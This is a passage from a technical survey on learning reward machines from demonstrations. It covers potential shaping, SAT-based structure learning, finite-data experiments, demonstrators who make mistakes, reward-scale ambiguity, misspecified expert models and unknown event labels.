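Over an episode, the added terms form a telescoping sum. Each potential enters with a plus sign when the machine arrives in a state and with a minus sign when it moves on, and the discounting makes the two cancel. This leaves only $-\Phi(u)$, the term for the state where the sum began. The value of every action in the pair $(s,u)$ therefore falls by $\Phi(u)$, and the differences between actions stay the same. The policies of the Boltzmann expert and the maximum-causal-entropy expert depend only on those differences, so neither policy changes.

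In "coffee, then office", let the potential be 1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the other two states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards become:

| Event | Original reward | Reward with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each further step with the coffee | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delivering it to the office | 1 | 0 |

The new machine gives a positive reward for picking up the coffee, a negative reward for carrying it, and no reward for delivering it. On the four-step detour, the expert receives 0.9 at the second step and −0.1 at the third, so the discounted total is $0.81 \times 0.9 - 0.729 \times 0.1 = 0.6561$, the same as before.

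This kind of equivalence holds in every building, so an apprentice can use either machine to plan a new route. However, it depends on the discount factor. If the apprentice's discount factor is 0.5 and value is measured from the moment it picks up the coffee, then under the original machine, delivering two steps later is worth 0.25 and never delivering is worth 0. Under the new machine, these values are 0.85 and 0.8, so the apprentice gains little by delivering the coffee.

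Topper and colleagues' learner recovered a machine exactly partly because it chose rewards from a short list, such as 0 and 1. The list excludes 0.9 and −0.1, which removes an ambiguity that no demonstrations could remove. Zhou and Li's learner fits continuous rewards, so it can face the full ambiguity unless the designer's constraints exclude it. If the potential of "has coffee" is $c$, the three rewards are $0.9c$, $-0.1c$ and $1-c$. These rewards vary together along a line as $c$ changes, and a Gaussian with independent holes cannot represent that dependence.

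With a one-state machine, as Shehab and colleagues note, policy equivalence reduces to the notion in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, which deals with ordinary rewards. There the ambiguity is larger. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the counterpart of $1/\beta$. Any function $v$ gives a reward that explains the policy $\pi$ perfectly, so there is one free number for every environment state. In a product process there would be one for every pair $(s,u)$. A reward machine reads only labels, however, and most of these rewards would require it to know the exact cell. Take a patrol task with 16 cells, four labels and four machine states. An unrestricted reward on the product process has 64 free numbers. The reward machine has 16 rewards in all, and a potential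 on its states always leaves four free numbers, so exact knowledge of the policy fixes at most 12 combinations of them.

Demonstrations can reveal even less about the rewards when the environment is random. Suppose the only source of coffee and mail is a kiosk that gives out one or the other with equal probability. If a one-state machine assigns a reward to each, behaviour depends only on the average of the two rewards.

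### From differences in behaviour to machine states

Shehab and colleagues' algorithm relies on a lemma. If the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two label histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. If they had led to the same state, the expert would have been in the same pair $(s,u)$ both times and used the same action probabilities. In the corridor, the expert's change of direction in the middle cell shows that collecting the coffee changed the machine state.

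The lemma requires only that the expert's policy is a fixed function of the cell and the machine state. It doesn't require the Boltzmann model, maximum entropy or a value for $\beta$, so a learner could get the structure right even with a poor model of how the expert makes mistakes. The later reward step does need a model of those mistakes.

The reverse of the lemma is false, because an expert may behave identically in two different machine states. The algorithm deals with this by looking for the smallest machine that keeps the conflicting histories apart:

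1. Compare every pair of label histories up to a chosen length (the "depth"), and record each pair after which the expert's action probabilities differ in some cell.
2. Describe an unknown machine with $n$ states by yes-or-no variables, one for each statement of the form "label $k$ moves the machine from state $i$ to state $j$". Every label must lead from each state to exactly one state.
3. For each recorded pair, require the two histories to end in different states.
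4. Start with $n = 1$ and give the problem to a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values for such variables or proves that there are none. If there are none, add a state and try again.
5. Build the product process for the resulting machine and fit the rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, restricted to rewards that depend only on the machine state and the label.

For the patrol task, step 2 gives 64 variables, and there are $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible transition tables. Unlike Topper and colleagues' search, the solver doesn't have to plan in any of them, and planning is needed only at the end, for one structure.

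An optional rule reduces the computation. It requires that a label which moves the machine into a state does not also move it out of that state, so standing in room A for a second step has no further effect. The learner can then ignore immediate repetitions of a label. In the patrol task, this cuts the number of recorded pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about 7 seconds to 0.8, and it saves even more time in writing out the constraints. But the rule excludes some machines, including the two-state machine mentioned earlier that checks whether the number of coffees is even.

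The algorithm needs the event labels, though Shehab and colleagues have since extended it to learn them together with the machine.

### How long the histories must be

A table that stops at some depth may miss a change in behaviour that comes later. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the true machine has at most $u_{\max}$ states, a depth of

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

is always enough for the learner to recover a policy-equivalent machine.

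The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the solver's machine satisfies every constraint up to this depth but fails on longer histories. Then two long histories lead the solver's machine to the same state, although the expert behaves differently after them in some cell $s^*$. We run the solver's machine and the true machine side by side along one of these histories. Each step has a cell, a state of the solver's machine and a state of the true machine, so there are at most $|S| \times u_{\max} \times u_{\max}$ possible combinations. A history with more steps than this must repeat a combination, and we can cut out the loop in between without changing where the history ends.

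Cutting out all the loops in this way leaves two histories within the depth limit. Both still end in $s^*$, and they still lead to the same state in the solver's machine but to different states in the true machine. The expert therefore behaves differently after them, so the solver's constraints included this pair and the solver violated them. This contradicts the starting assumption.

For the patrol task the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$. A table of that depth would be unusable, because with four labels there are up to $4^{256}$, or about $10^{154}$, histories of that length, but a depth of 6 was enough. A learner can sometimes confirm that a depth is enough without reaching the bound. The true machine always satisfies the constraints, so if all the machines that satisfy them, up to the maximum size, are equivalent to one another, the true machine is equivalent to them too.

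### Patrolling rooms and stacking blocks

Shehab and colleagues first tested the algorithm with exact policies. In the patrol task, which they take from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent must repeatedly visit rooms A, B, C and D in order on a four-by-four grid where it sometimes slips. It receives a reward of 1 each time it completes the round. In a second version, a hallway separates the rooms.

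The other two tasks use three coloured blocks and three piles, which allow 60 arrangements. In one, the robot must produce arrangements a, b and c in that order. In the other, it must produce a and then b without passing through arrangement d.

| Task | Depth used | Depth guaranteed to be enough | Recorded pairs | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
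| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | The true one and its renamings |
| Stack a, b, c | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 2, both the true one |
| Stack a, b, avoid d | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | More than 1,000 with four states |

The hallway has fewer cells than the original patrol grid, so its bound is smaller, but it needs longer histories. The agent can't go from A to B without crossing the hallway, and the shortest history that leads to the last stage has five labels instead of three. The depth that suffices in practice therefore depends on the layout, but the number of cells is the only part of the layout that affects the bound.

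The experts in these tests had $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, which makes them as careless as the expert with $\beta = 1$ in the delivery task. Their carelessness did no harm because the learner knew the exact probabilities, and any difference between two entries, however slight, counts as proof of different machine states. Someone estimating the probabilities from data would need a great many demonstrations to detect slight differences.

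### The forbidden arrangement

In the last task, the true machine has four states. Once the robot has properly stacked a and then b, it enters a "finished" state and receives 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d on the way, it immediately receives 0.2 but enters a "spoiled" state, where it never receives any further reward. Actions don't affect the reward in either state, so the expert chooses them uniformly at random.

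The histories "a, other, b" and "a, other, d, b" therefore lead to identical behaviour, although only the first is a success. No pair of histories forces the solver to distinguish the finished state from the spoiled one. With four states, it can connect these two in many ways, so more than 1,000 machines fit. With three states, it finds a single machine, apart from renaming, which merges the two.

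A potential shows why three states are enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step from arrival onwards is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If the finished state has a potential of 10 and the others have 0, the reward in the finished state becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$ at each step, and the reward for moving into it becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The finished state is then indistinguishable from the spoiled state, which also gives no reward and leads nowhere else. The learner can merge the two into one final state, with a reward of 10 for entering it by b and 0.2 for entering it by d.

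The three-state machine still makes d a bad choice, and an apprentice who plans with its rewards will behave as they would with the original machine's in any environment with the same discount factor. The merged state causes problems when someone uses the machine state to judge what has happened. A supervisor who checks whether the robot has reached the final state would approve a run that went through d. In a pass-or-fail automaton like those of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the merged state would have to be accepting or rejecting, so both histories would pass or both would fail. If someone later added a stage for the robot to do only after a proper stack, the merged machine would have no state reached only by a proper stack from which to start it.

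A prior that favours small machines is usually mild enough for the data to override. But no number of demonstrations would remove a penalty like Strelioff and Crutchfield's factor of 55 per extra state from the posterior odds between the three-state machine and any one of its four-state equivalents. The small machine would look well supported, but only because of the prior. Its lead would not be evidence that the expert sees no difference between a proper stack and a spoiled one.

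Topper and colleagues fix the number of states in advance, so they don't have to choose between three and four, but the ambiguity remains. With four states, they would use their preference for self-transitions to choose among more than 1,000 machines that fit equally well.

A second environment resolved the tie between coffee and mail in the delivery task, but it would not help here, because the expert would act at random in both final states in any environment. A different discount factor would help. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 at every step is worth only 2, so an expert with the true machine would be less keen to finish than one with the three-state machine, whose reward is fixed at 10. Sessions that might end at any moment would have the same effect as a lower discount factor if the expert knew about the risk. Otherwise, the learner could ask the expert whether the second history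 counts as a success.

### When the demonstrations are finite

The journal version of the paper drops the assumption that the policy is known exactly. Shehab and colleagues instead estimate the table by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state after each label history. They record a pair of histories only when finite-sample confidence bounds indicate a real difference, and a threshold $\alpha$ controls how strict the test is.

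This takes a lot of data. With four actions, the learner needs about 4,500 visits to the same cell after the same history before a standard inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most 0.05 in total. Each history also has its own counts. In the patrol task, "A, B" and "A, B, C, D, A, B" lead to the same machine state, so a Bayesian learner scoring the true machine would combine the actions taken after both. The table can't combine them because the learner hasn't yet inferred that the two histories lead to the same state.

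The table below shows how many machines still fit the two block-stacking tasks as simulated demonstrations accumulate. Each demonstration has 20 steps, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Each task counts twice because of renaming, so 2 is the best possible result.

| Demonstrations | Stack a, b, c | Stack a, b, avoid d |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 40 |
| 200 | – | 8 |
| 500 | – | 8 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 12 | – |
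| 5,000 | 4 | – |
| 10,000 | 4 | – |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the first task, 5,000 demonstrations left only one wrong alternative. Under that machine, a robot that has completed a and b goes back a stage if it produces a again, whereas under the true machine it stays at the same stage. Removing this alternative took somewhere between 100,000 and a million demonstrations.

In the second task, one alternative machine remained even after a million demonstrations. It stays in the same state when the robot passes through the forbidden arrangement, d. To rule it out, the learner has to compare what the expert does on returning to a after passing through d with what it does on returning to a without passing through d. But the expert tends to avoid d and acts at random after passing through it, so it gets back to a only by luck. More data of the same kind would eventually rule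 out this alternative, but it would not distinguish the merged final states. The learner couldn't tell these two situations apart from the number of surviving machines alone.

### A robot arm and thirsty mice

With noisy data, some of the recorded pairs are wrong, as happened with a simulated robot arm that had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. Shehab and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning and changed its target each time it reached one, without using a reward machine. They divided the arm's positions and speeds into 17.4 million states and recorded a million trajectories of 160 steps each.

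At $\alpha = 0.001$, the learner recorded 1,472 pairs, of which 1.9%, or about 28, were wrong. A wrong pair requires two histories to end in different states when they should end in the same one, and no machine could satisfy all the constraints. The learner therefore solved a weighted version of the problem, which assigns each constraint a weight and minimizes the total weight of those broken. It found two machines, not counting renamings. When the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, the correct pairs left the same two machines, so the errors had not changed the result.

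The learner recovered the order of the targets almost completely, even though this expert didn't follow the soft Bellman equations. This suggests that the structure step can tolerate a wrong model of the expert. A Bayesian likelihood would have depended on such a model for every movement of the arm.

The real data come from an experiment reported in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice moved freely in darkness between their home cage and a maze with 63 branch points and 64 end nodes, one of which had a water port. Shehab and colleagues used 200 trajectories of 22 steps each from water-deprived mice. The labels were "water", "home" and "anywhere else".

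With a limit of two machine states, exactly one machine fitted. The mouse first heads for the water, and once it has drunk, it explores or goes home. This agrees with what other researchers have seen in the same animals.

The fitted rewards explain much less. About 92% of the action probabilities in the estimated policy were zero, mostly because the mice never visited those states or tried those actions. A maximum-entropy expert gives every action some probability, so the researchers raised all the values to at least 0.05 before fitting. The policy predicted from the inferred rewards was then at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's, only about 10% closer than a random policy, at 2.97. One of the three-state machines they found did slightly worse, at 2.71. The data therefore support a change in behaviour after drinking, but give little evidence of how much the mice value water, home or exploration.

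Even the change in behaviour has more than one explanation. The port released a new drop only every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. The model of the maze doesn't record whether the port is empty, and the second machine state could stand for "the port is empty" as easily as for "no longer thirsty".

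## Demonstrators who make mistakes

The thirsty mice did not behave much like a maximum-entropy expert, and people often don't either. Every method so far must assume how far the expert's behaviour can fall short of optimal, and that assumption affects which reward machines look plausible.

One approach uses no probabilities and assumes that the expert always completes the task but may waste some effort. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use it in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* to learn tasks written in linear temporal logic. The journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, adds proofs and an experiment on a real robot.

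### A limit on wasted effort

The demonstrator tries to satisfy a formula at the lowest cost, where the cost might be the length of the path. Let $c^*$ be the cost of the cheapest trajectory that satisfies the true formula. The learner assumes that the demonstration $\xi$ satisfies the formula and that

$$c(\xi) \le (1+\delta)\,c^*$$

for a known $\delta$. Any possible trajectory that costs less than $c(\xi)/(1+\delta)$ must then violate the true formula, because otherwise the demonstrator would have wasted more than the limit allows. This gives the learner examples of failure without anyone having to demonstrate one.

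The search works as follows:

1. Find a formula of the current size that accepts all the demonstrations and rejects all the known failures.
2. Use a planner to look for a trajectory that satisfies this formula and costs less than $c(\xi)/(1+\delta)$.
3. If there is one, add it to the failures and go back to step 1. If there is none for any demonstration, return the formula.
4. If no formula of the current size is left, allow a larger one.

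If the planner never misses a lower-cost trajectory, the search returns the shortest consistent formula. DISS, the search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, also generates examples labelled as failures, but those labels are guesses that it may later reverse. In the present search, the labels are certain as long as $\delta$ is large enough.

In the delivery task, let the cost be the number of steps. The expert's detour past the coffee takes 4 steps. If $\delta = 0.2$, any trip shorter than $4/1.2 \approx 3.33$ steps must be a failure. The direct route satisfies "office" in 2 steps, so the learner rejects that formula. "Coffee, then office" takes at least 4 steps, so the learner keeps it. If $\delta = 1$, the threshold falls to 2 steps. The direct route is no longer shorter than the threshold, so the learner keeps both formulas.

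In general, a formula is in the consistent set if the demonstration satisfies it and its lowest-cost solution has cost at least $c(\xi)/(1+\delta)$. Raising $\delta$ lowers this threshold, which can add formulas to the set but never remove any. The likelihood is constant inside the set and zero outside it, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the set.

Setting $\delta$ too low does more damage. Suppose the expert wanders a little and takes 5 steps to fetch the coffee and reach the office. With $\delta = 0.2$, the threshold is 4.17 steps. The 4-step trip is below it, so the learner labels that trip a failure and rejects the true formula, and no later demonstration can restore it. A Boltzmann likelihood would only have made the true formula less probable.

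Chou and colleagues suggest estimating $\delta$ from repeated attempts at the same task. They fit a Weibull distribution, which describes the minimum of many random values, to the costs of the attempts and use its lower end as an estimate of $c^*$. In a simulated test with 25 attempts, the lowest cost was 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.008, slightly above the true value of 0.007, so it erred in the safe direction. However, the method treats waste as random variation. If the demonstrator makes the same needless detour every time, the estimated minimum will include it, $\delta$ will come out close to zero, and the learner will search for a rule that makes the detour necessary.

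Running a planner for every candidate takes a lot of computing, so the learner can also use a local test called spec-optimality, which takes less. If the demonstrator could have saved effort by skipping a visit or ignoring an obstacle, then the formula must require that visit or forbid that obstacle. A path that goes out of its way to visit two regions therefore rules out "visit either region". It doesn't rule out "visit both in any order", even if the other order would have been shorter, because the test covers only small changes to the path. Chou and colleagues prove that every formula that makes the demonstrations globally optimal also passes the local test, and that the demonstrations satisfy every formula that passes it. The set of all formulas that the demonstrations satisfy is the largest, and it includes "anything counts".

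If the learner doesn't know where the regions are, it can estimate them using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that hold wherever a small change can't lower the cost without breaking a constraint. A path that bends for no known reason probably touches the edge of an unknown region. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the equations hold only roughly, so the learner picks the regions that come closest to satisfying them. Chou and colleagues warn that demonstrations far from optimal can make these estimates inaccurate. The logical structure is less sensitive, because the lowest-cost solutions of different formulas tend to fall into a few groups with gaps between their costs, and an error in $\delta$ matters only if it moves the threshold across a gap.

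### From floor maps to a robot arm

| Task | Demonstrations | $\delta$ | Wrong formulas rejected first | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a mug, use the coffee machine, go to a goal | 2, on different floor maps | – | 1 | – |
| Simulated arm: press a tap, take a cup, serve it upright | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | About 90 minutes |
| Simulated quadrotor: visit three regions, avoid a building | 4 | – | None (solved in one step) | 44 minutes |
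| Real arm: pack soup, deliver it, then pack a second item | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 5 minutes |

The learner recovered the true formula in all four tasks. For the quadrotor it also recovered the cost weights, and with all four demonstrations it could determine the exact boundaries of the regions. People recorded the demonstrations for both arms in virtual reality. The real arm then did its task in a room with different furniture and objects in different places.

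With only one floor map, the learner missed the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the shortest route already visited them in that order. On the second map, the demonstrator had to double back to follow the rule, which showed that the order mattered. Irrelevant events caused little trouble. Both demonstrations for the simulated arm passed through a region unrelated to the task, but this took no extra effort and the formula didn't need to account for it.

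The result with $\delta = 0.7$ shows that even a loose limit can rule out the wrong formulas when each of them allows a much lower-cost path. But Chou and colleagues don't vary $\delta$ within a task, so we can't tell how quickly the consistent set grows as the limit loosens.

All these demonstrators completed the task. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) relaxes a related assumption for traces that contain recording errors. For each recorded trace, its learner requires the formula to accept at least one trace that differs from the recorded one in at most a set number of entries. In the paper's tests, this gave formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. The same idea could cover an expert's occasional failure by treating it as a success with a few entries changed. The allowed number of differences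 would then play the part of $\delta$, because a larger number makes each requirement easier to meet and leaves more formulas.

### Beta and the scale of rewards

In the Boltzmann likelihood, $\beta$ does the work of $\delta$. The Bellman equation shows why demonstrations can't separate it from the scale of the rewards. Suppose we multiply every reward in a machine by a positive number $c$. If $Q^*$ solves the Bellman equation for the old rewards, then multiplying both sides by $c$ gives

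$$cQ^*(s,u,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} cQ^*(s',u',a')\,\big],$$

so $cQ^*$ solves it for the new ones. The equation has only one solution, so every action value has been multiplied by $c$, and the expert's choice probabilities are proportional to $e^{\beta c Q^*}$. Only the product $\beta c$ affects behaviour. The same is true under maximum causal entropy, where $\beta$ appears only in the term $\beta r$. For pass-or-fail tasks this does no harm, because the fitted success rate takes care of the product.

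Fixing the possible reward values in advance can separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards. If the only values are 0 and 1, no machine can be a rescaled copy of another, so the frequency of mistakes is evidence about $\beta$. Allowing more values can bring the problem back. With 0, 1 and 2, a machine that gives 1 for reaching the office predicts the same behavior as one that gives 2, if the first machine's expert has twice the $\beta$. Topper and colleagues allowed these three values in their Multi Coffee world, but they had set $\beta$ to 50 by hand. Even with an unknown $\beta$, their true machine would have had no rescaled copy. It uses both 1 and 2, so doubling its rewards would require a 4 and halving them would require a 0.5, and neither value is allowed.

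### Averaging over an unknown beta

When the rewards are fixed but $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can average over it:

$$P(D \mid R) = \int p(\beta) \prod_t \pi_{R,\beta}(a_t \mid s_t,u_t)\, d\beta.$$

This takes little extra work for the Boltzmann expert, because the optimal action values don't depend on $\beta$ and solving the planning problem once is enough for every value. With maximum causal entropy, the problem must be solved again for each $\beta$.

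Averaging changes how mistakes count. Suppose the expert faces the same two options $K$ times, one better than the other by $\Delta$ according to machine $R$, and picks the worse one $m$ times. With $\beta$ fixed, the likelihood is

$$\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta m}}{(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})^K},$$

and each additional mistake divides it by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. With $\beta$ unknown, the first few mistakes also suggest that the expert is careless, which makes later mistakes less surprising. If the mistake rate $x = m/K$ is between 0 and 1/2 and $K$ is large, the log-likelihood is roughly

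$$K\,[\,x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\,] - \tfrac12 \ln K,$$

plus a constant. It depends on how often the expert's choices conflict with the machine, not on a value of $\beta$ that someone chose beforehand.

The delivery task shows how much this can matter. The table compares machine A ("coffee, then office") with machine C ("mail, then office") after 100 trips. Machine C makes the expert indifferent because there is no mail. Positive numbers favour A.

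| Direct trips out of 100 | Log odds of A against C, $\beta = 10$ | Log odds, $\beta$ uniform between 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 34.1 |
| 12 | −9.6 | 29.8 |
| 30 | −127.7 | 5.1 |

With 12 direct trips, the learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ favours C by about 14,000 to 1, although the expert walked past the coffee 88 times. The learner that averages over $\beta$ still strongly favours A.

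Averaging over $\beta$ also widens the posterior among machines that explain the behaviour badly. As $\beta$ approaches 0, every machine predicts random choices, so no machine's averaged likelihood can fall very far below C's. After 100 detours in a row, the odds of C against machine B ("office") are about $10^{45}$ to 1 at $\beta = 10$, but only about 155 to 1 when $\beta$ is unknown.

### Slips and habits

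Treating $\beta$ as unknown accounts for an expert who makes random mistakes, but not for one who makes the same mistake every time. If the task is "coffee, then mail, then office" and the expert always forgets the mail, the demonstrations look exactly like correct demonstrations of "coffee, then office".

Suppose the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, and an expert who wants the mail forgets it on 10% of trips, independently each time. After five trips without mail, the odds favour the shorter task by 100,000 to 1, and they keep growing with each further trip without mail. Now suppose the learner's prior includes a 2% chance that an expert who wants the mail always forgets it. Five trips without mail then have a probability of just over 0.02 under the longer task, so the odds favour the shorter task by only about 50 to 1, and they stay there however many more trips without mail follow.

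The prior probability of the habit alone sets the limit of 50 to 1, much as the hidden label on cell X imposed a ceiling. This time, each tied explanation pairs a machine with a way of pursuing it.

### Can behaviour separate goals from biases?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of an agent's rationality and biases. The learner knows the policy perfectly and tries to work out which planner and reward produced it.

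Without further assumptions about how the demonstrator plans, any reward is compatible with the demonstrations. For any policy, there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward is. Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can ignore the reward there too.

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

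- the agent has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always returns the observed policy;
- the agent gets a reward for exactly the actions it takes, and greedily maximises the immediate reward;
- the agent gets a penalty for exactly those actions, and greedily minimises the immediate reward.

A short program can build each absurd explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy, and any correct explanation already contains enough information to produce the policy. Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner in an explanation gives another of nearly the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a realistic explanation of human behaviour is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify details such as how strongly each bias affects each decision, and people disagree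 about which decisions are irrational.

Their setting uses ordinary rewards, but they note that the state can include the whole history, so the argument extends to reward machines. Some of the absurd explanations drop out, because a machine that reads only labels such as "coffee" usually can't reward individual actions. But flipping the sign of every reward in the "coffee, then office" machine leaves its states and transitions unchanged, and the flipped machine explains the same deliveries if the expert is trying to minimise reward. A prior based only on the number of self-transitions and zero rewards gives both machines the same probability.

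One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a contrived language could make the realistic explanation the shortest. Their result applies to languages in which simple operations, such as flipping a sign, have short programs, which seems a fair restriction.

Another objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a small number will be enough.

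In practice, a learner can consider a short list of biases instead of every possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. With a short list, a second environment can help again. In the delivery task, a coffee-fetcher who looks only three steps ahead can't see the reward at the end of the four-step detour and chooses at random, like an expert with machine C. If the detour took three steps, the same person would favour it, but an expert with machine C would not.

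Learning the biases from scratch is harder. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to do this in 2019 using demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge.

Bayesian inference of reward machines is still possible despite the theorem, because every method in this field assumes something about the planner. But a posterior over machines is only as good as that assumption, which we can't fully test using the demonstrations.

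### When the expert model is wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. The available evidence concerns ordinary rewards, not reward machines.

Hong and colleagues consider a learner that picks the most likely reward under its model of the expert. They prove that, with continuous actions, an expert who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state can still push the squared error in the reward parameters above half of its largest possible value. But this expert has to deviate at exactly the actions that end up in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

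The encouraging result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the parameters change, and it must be positive. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. In gridworlds and the game *Lunar Lander*, though, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases or with data from people.

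The bound could apply to the reward values of a machine whose structure is known, but only after the learner removes the freedom to add potentials, because that freedom would make $c$ zero.

It can't apply to the structure, because a transition can't be slightly wrong. Suppose the expert actually follows a policy $q$. The average evidence per episode for machine $R$ over machine $R'$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{R'}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_R),$$

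so with enough data the posterior settles on the machine whose modelled expert behaves most like the real one. In the delivery task with an assumed $\beta$ of 10, this is machine A if the coffee-fetcher takes the detour on more than 89.5% of trips. Between 32% and 89.5%, it is machine C. An expert who takes the detour 90% of the time leads the learner to the right machine, and one who does so 89% of the time leads it to the wrong one. In both cases the learner eventually becomes certain. A wrong expert model therefore doesn't necessarily show up as a wide posterior. A better check is to compare the winning machine's predictions with the data: C predicts 50% detours, which is nowhere near 89%.

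The threshold of 89.5% corresponds to a true $\beta$ of about 3.3. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ would identify any coffee-fetcher whose true $\beta$ is above about 0.5, though it would need more trips. In this task, underestimating the expert is safer than overestimating them.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the expert model are harmless, and their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much damage errors do. For ordinary rewards of unrestricted size, a wrong $\beta$ is harmless. If the true value is 5 and the learner assumes 10, it infers rewards half as large, and the best plan stays the same. When a reward machine's rewards are fixed at 0 and 1, the learner can't rescale them. It has to explain the extra mistakes by changing the machine's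 structure, which is how it ends up with "mail, then office".

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong values even for ordinary rewards. Suppose mail worth 1 is two steps away, coffee worth 1.2 is four steps away, and the expert can collect only one. If the expert's discount factor is 0.5, the mail's discounted value is 0.175 higher than the coffee's when the expert chooses. A learner that assumes 0.9 and knows $\beta$ and the value of the mail will infer that the coffee is worth only 0.97. An apprentice using these inferred values would choose the mail when both are equally far away, while the expert would choose the coffee. The same error can occur with reward machines, especially when a task has many stages and the reward comes late.

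Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the effect of an expert's biases with the effect of modelling them wrongly. They simulated experts with various kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision processes and a driving task. One learner was given the right model of the expert, and another always assumed a Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 10$. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one gridworld, a short-sighted expert went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a better one further off, and the Boltzmann learner inferred that the distant reward wasn't much better.

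When the learner knows the kind of irrationality, it can sometimes learn more than it would from a perfect expert. A perfect expert's choices show only which option is best, but the frequency of an imperfect expert's mistakes can also show how much better that option is. In the delivery task, a perfect coffee-fetcher always takes the detour, whether the delivery is worth 1 or 2. With a known $\beta$ of 1, an imperfect one takes it on 66% of trips when the delivery is worth 1 and 79% when it is worth 2.

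Mishaps can also reveal parts of a reward machine's structure, as the slip into the water did in the DISS experiment. Mistakes are even more informative if someone labels them, because the learner then doesn't have to infer which demonstrations went wrong. In one experiment, Roy and colleagues took strategies from different stages of an agent's training and gave their learner at least 30 good and 30 poor ones for each task. The good ones completed the task with probability at least 0.95, and the poor ones with probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

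## Event labels the learner cannot see

Apart from cell X in the delivery task, the learner has so far known where the coffee, the mail and the office are. In practice somebody has to write the labelling function, and has to rewrite it for each environment and task, as Krug and Neider point out. Without it, a reward machine has no connection to the environment. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes the function as what "grounds" a machine, because it turns each path into a sequence of labels, which the machine then turns into rewards.

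A learner without labels can't track a candidate machine's state through a demonstration. The demonstration records the cell the expert enters but not the label the machine read there, so the learner can't determine which machine state to use when looking up the probability of the expert's next action.

### Averaging over what the labels might be

Let $L$ be a possible labelling function and $P(L)$ its prior probability. The likelihood of a machine $R$ is then

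$$P(D \mid R) = \sum_L P(L) \prod_t \pi_{R,L}(a_t \mid s_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the state that $R$ reaches if $L$ is the true labelling. The policy also depends on $L$, because the expert knows where things are and plans accordingly. Each labelling therefore needs its own planning problem. In the delivery task there were only two labellings to consider, but a grid of 16 cells with four labels has $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, for every candidate machine.

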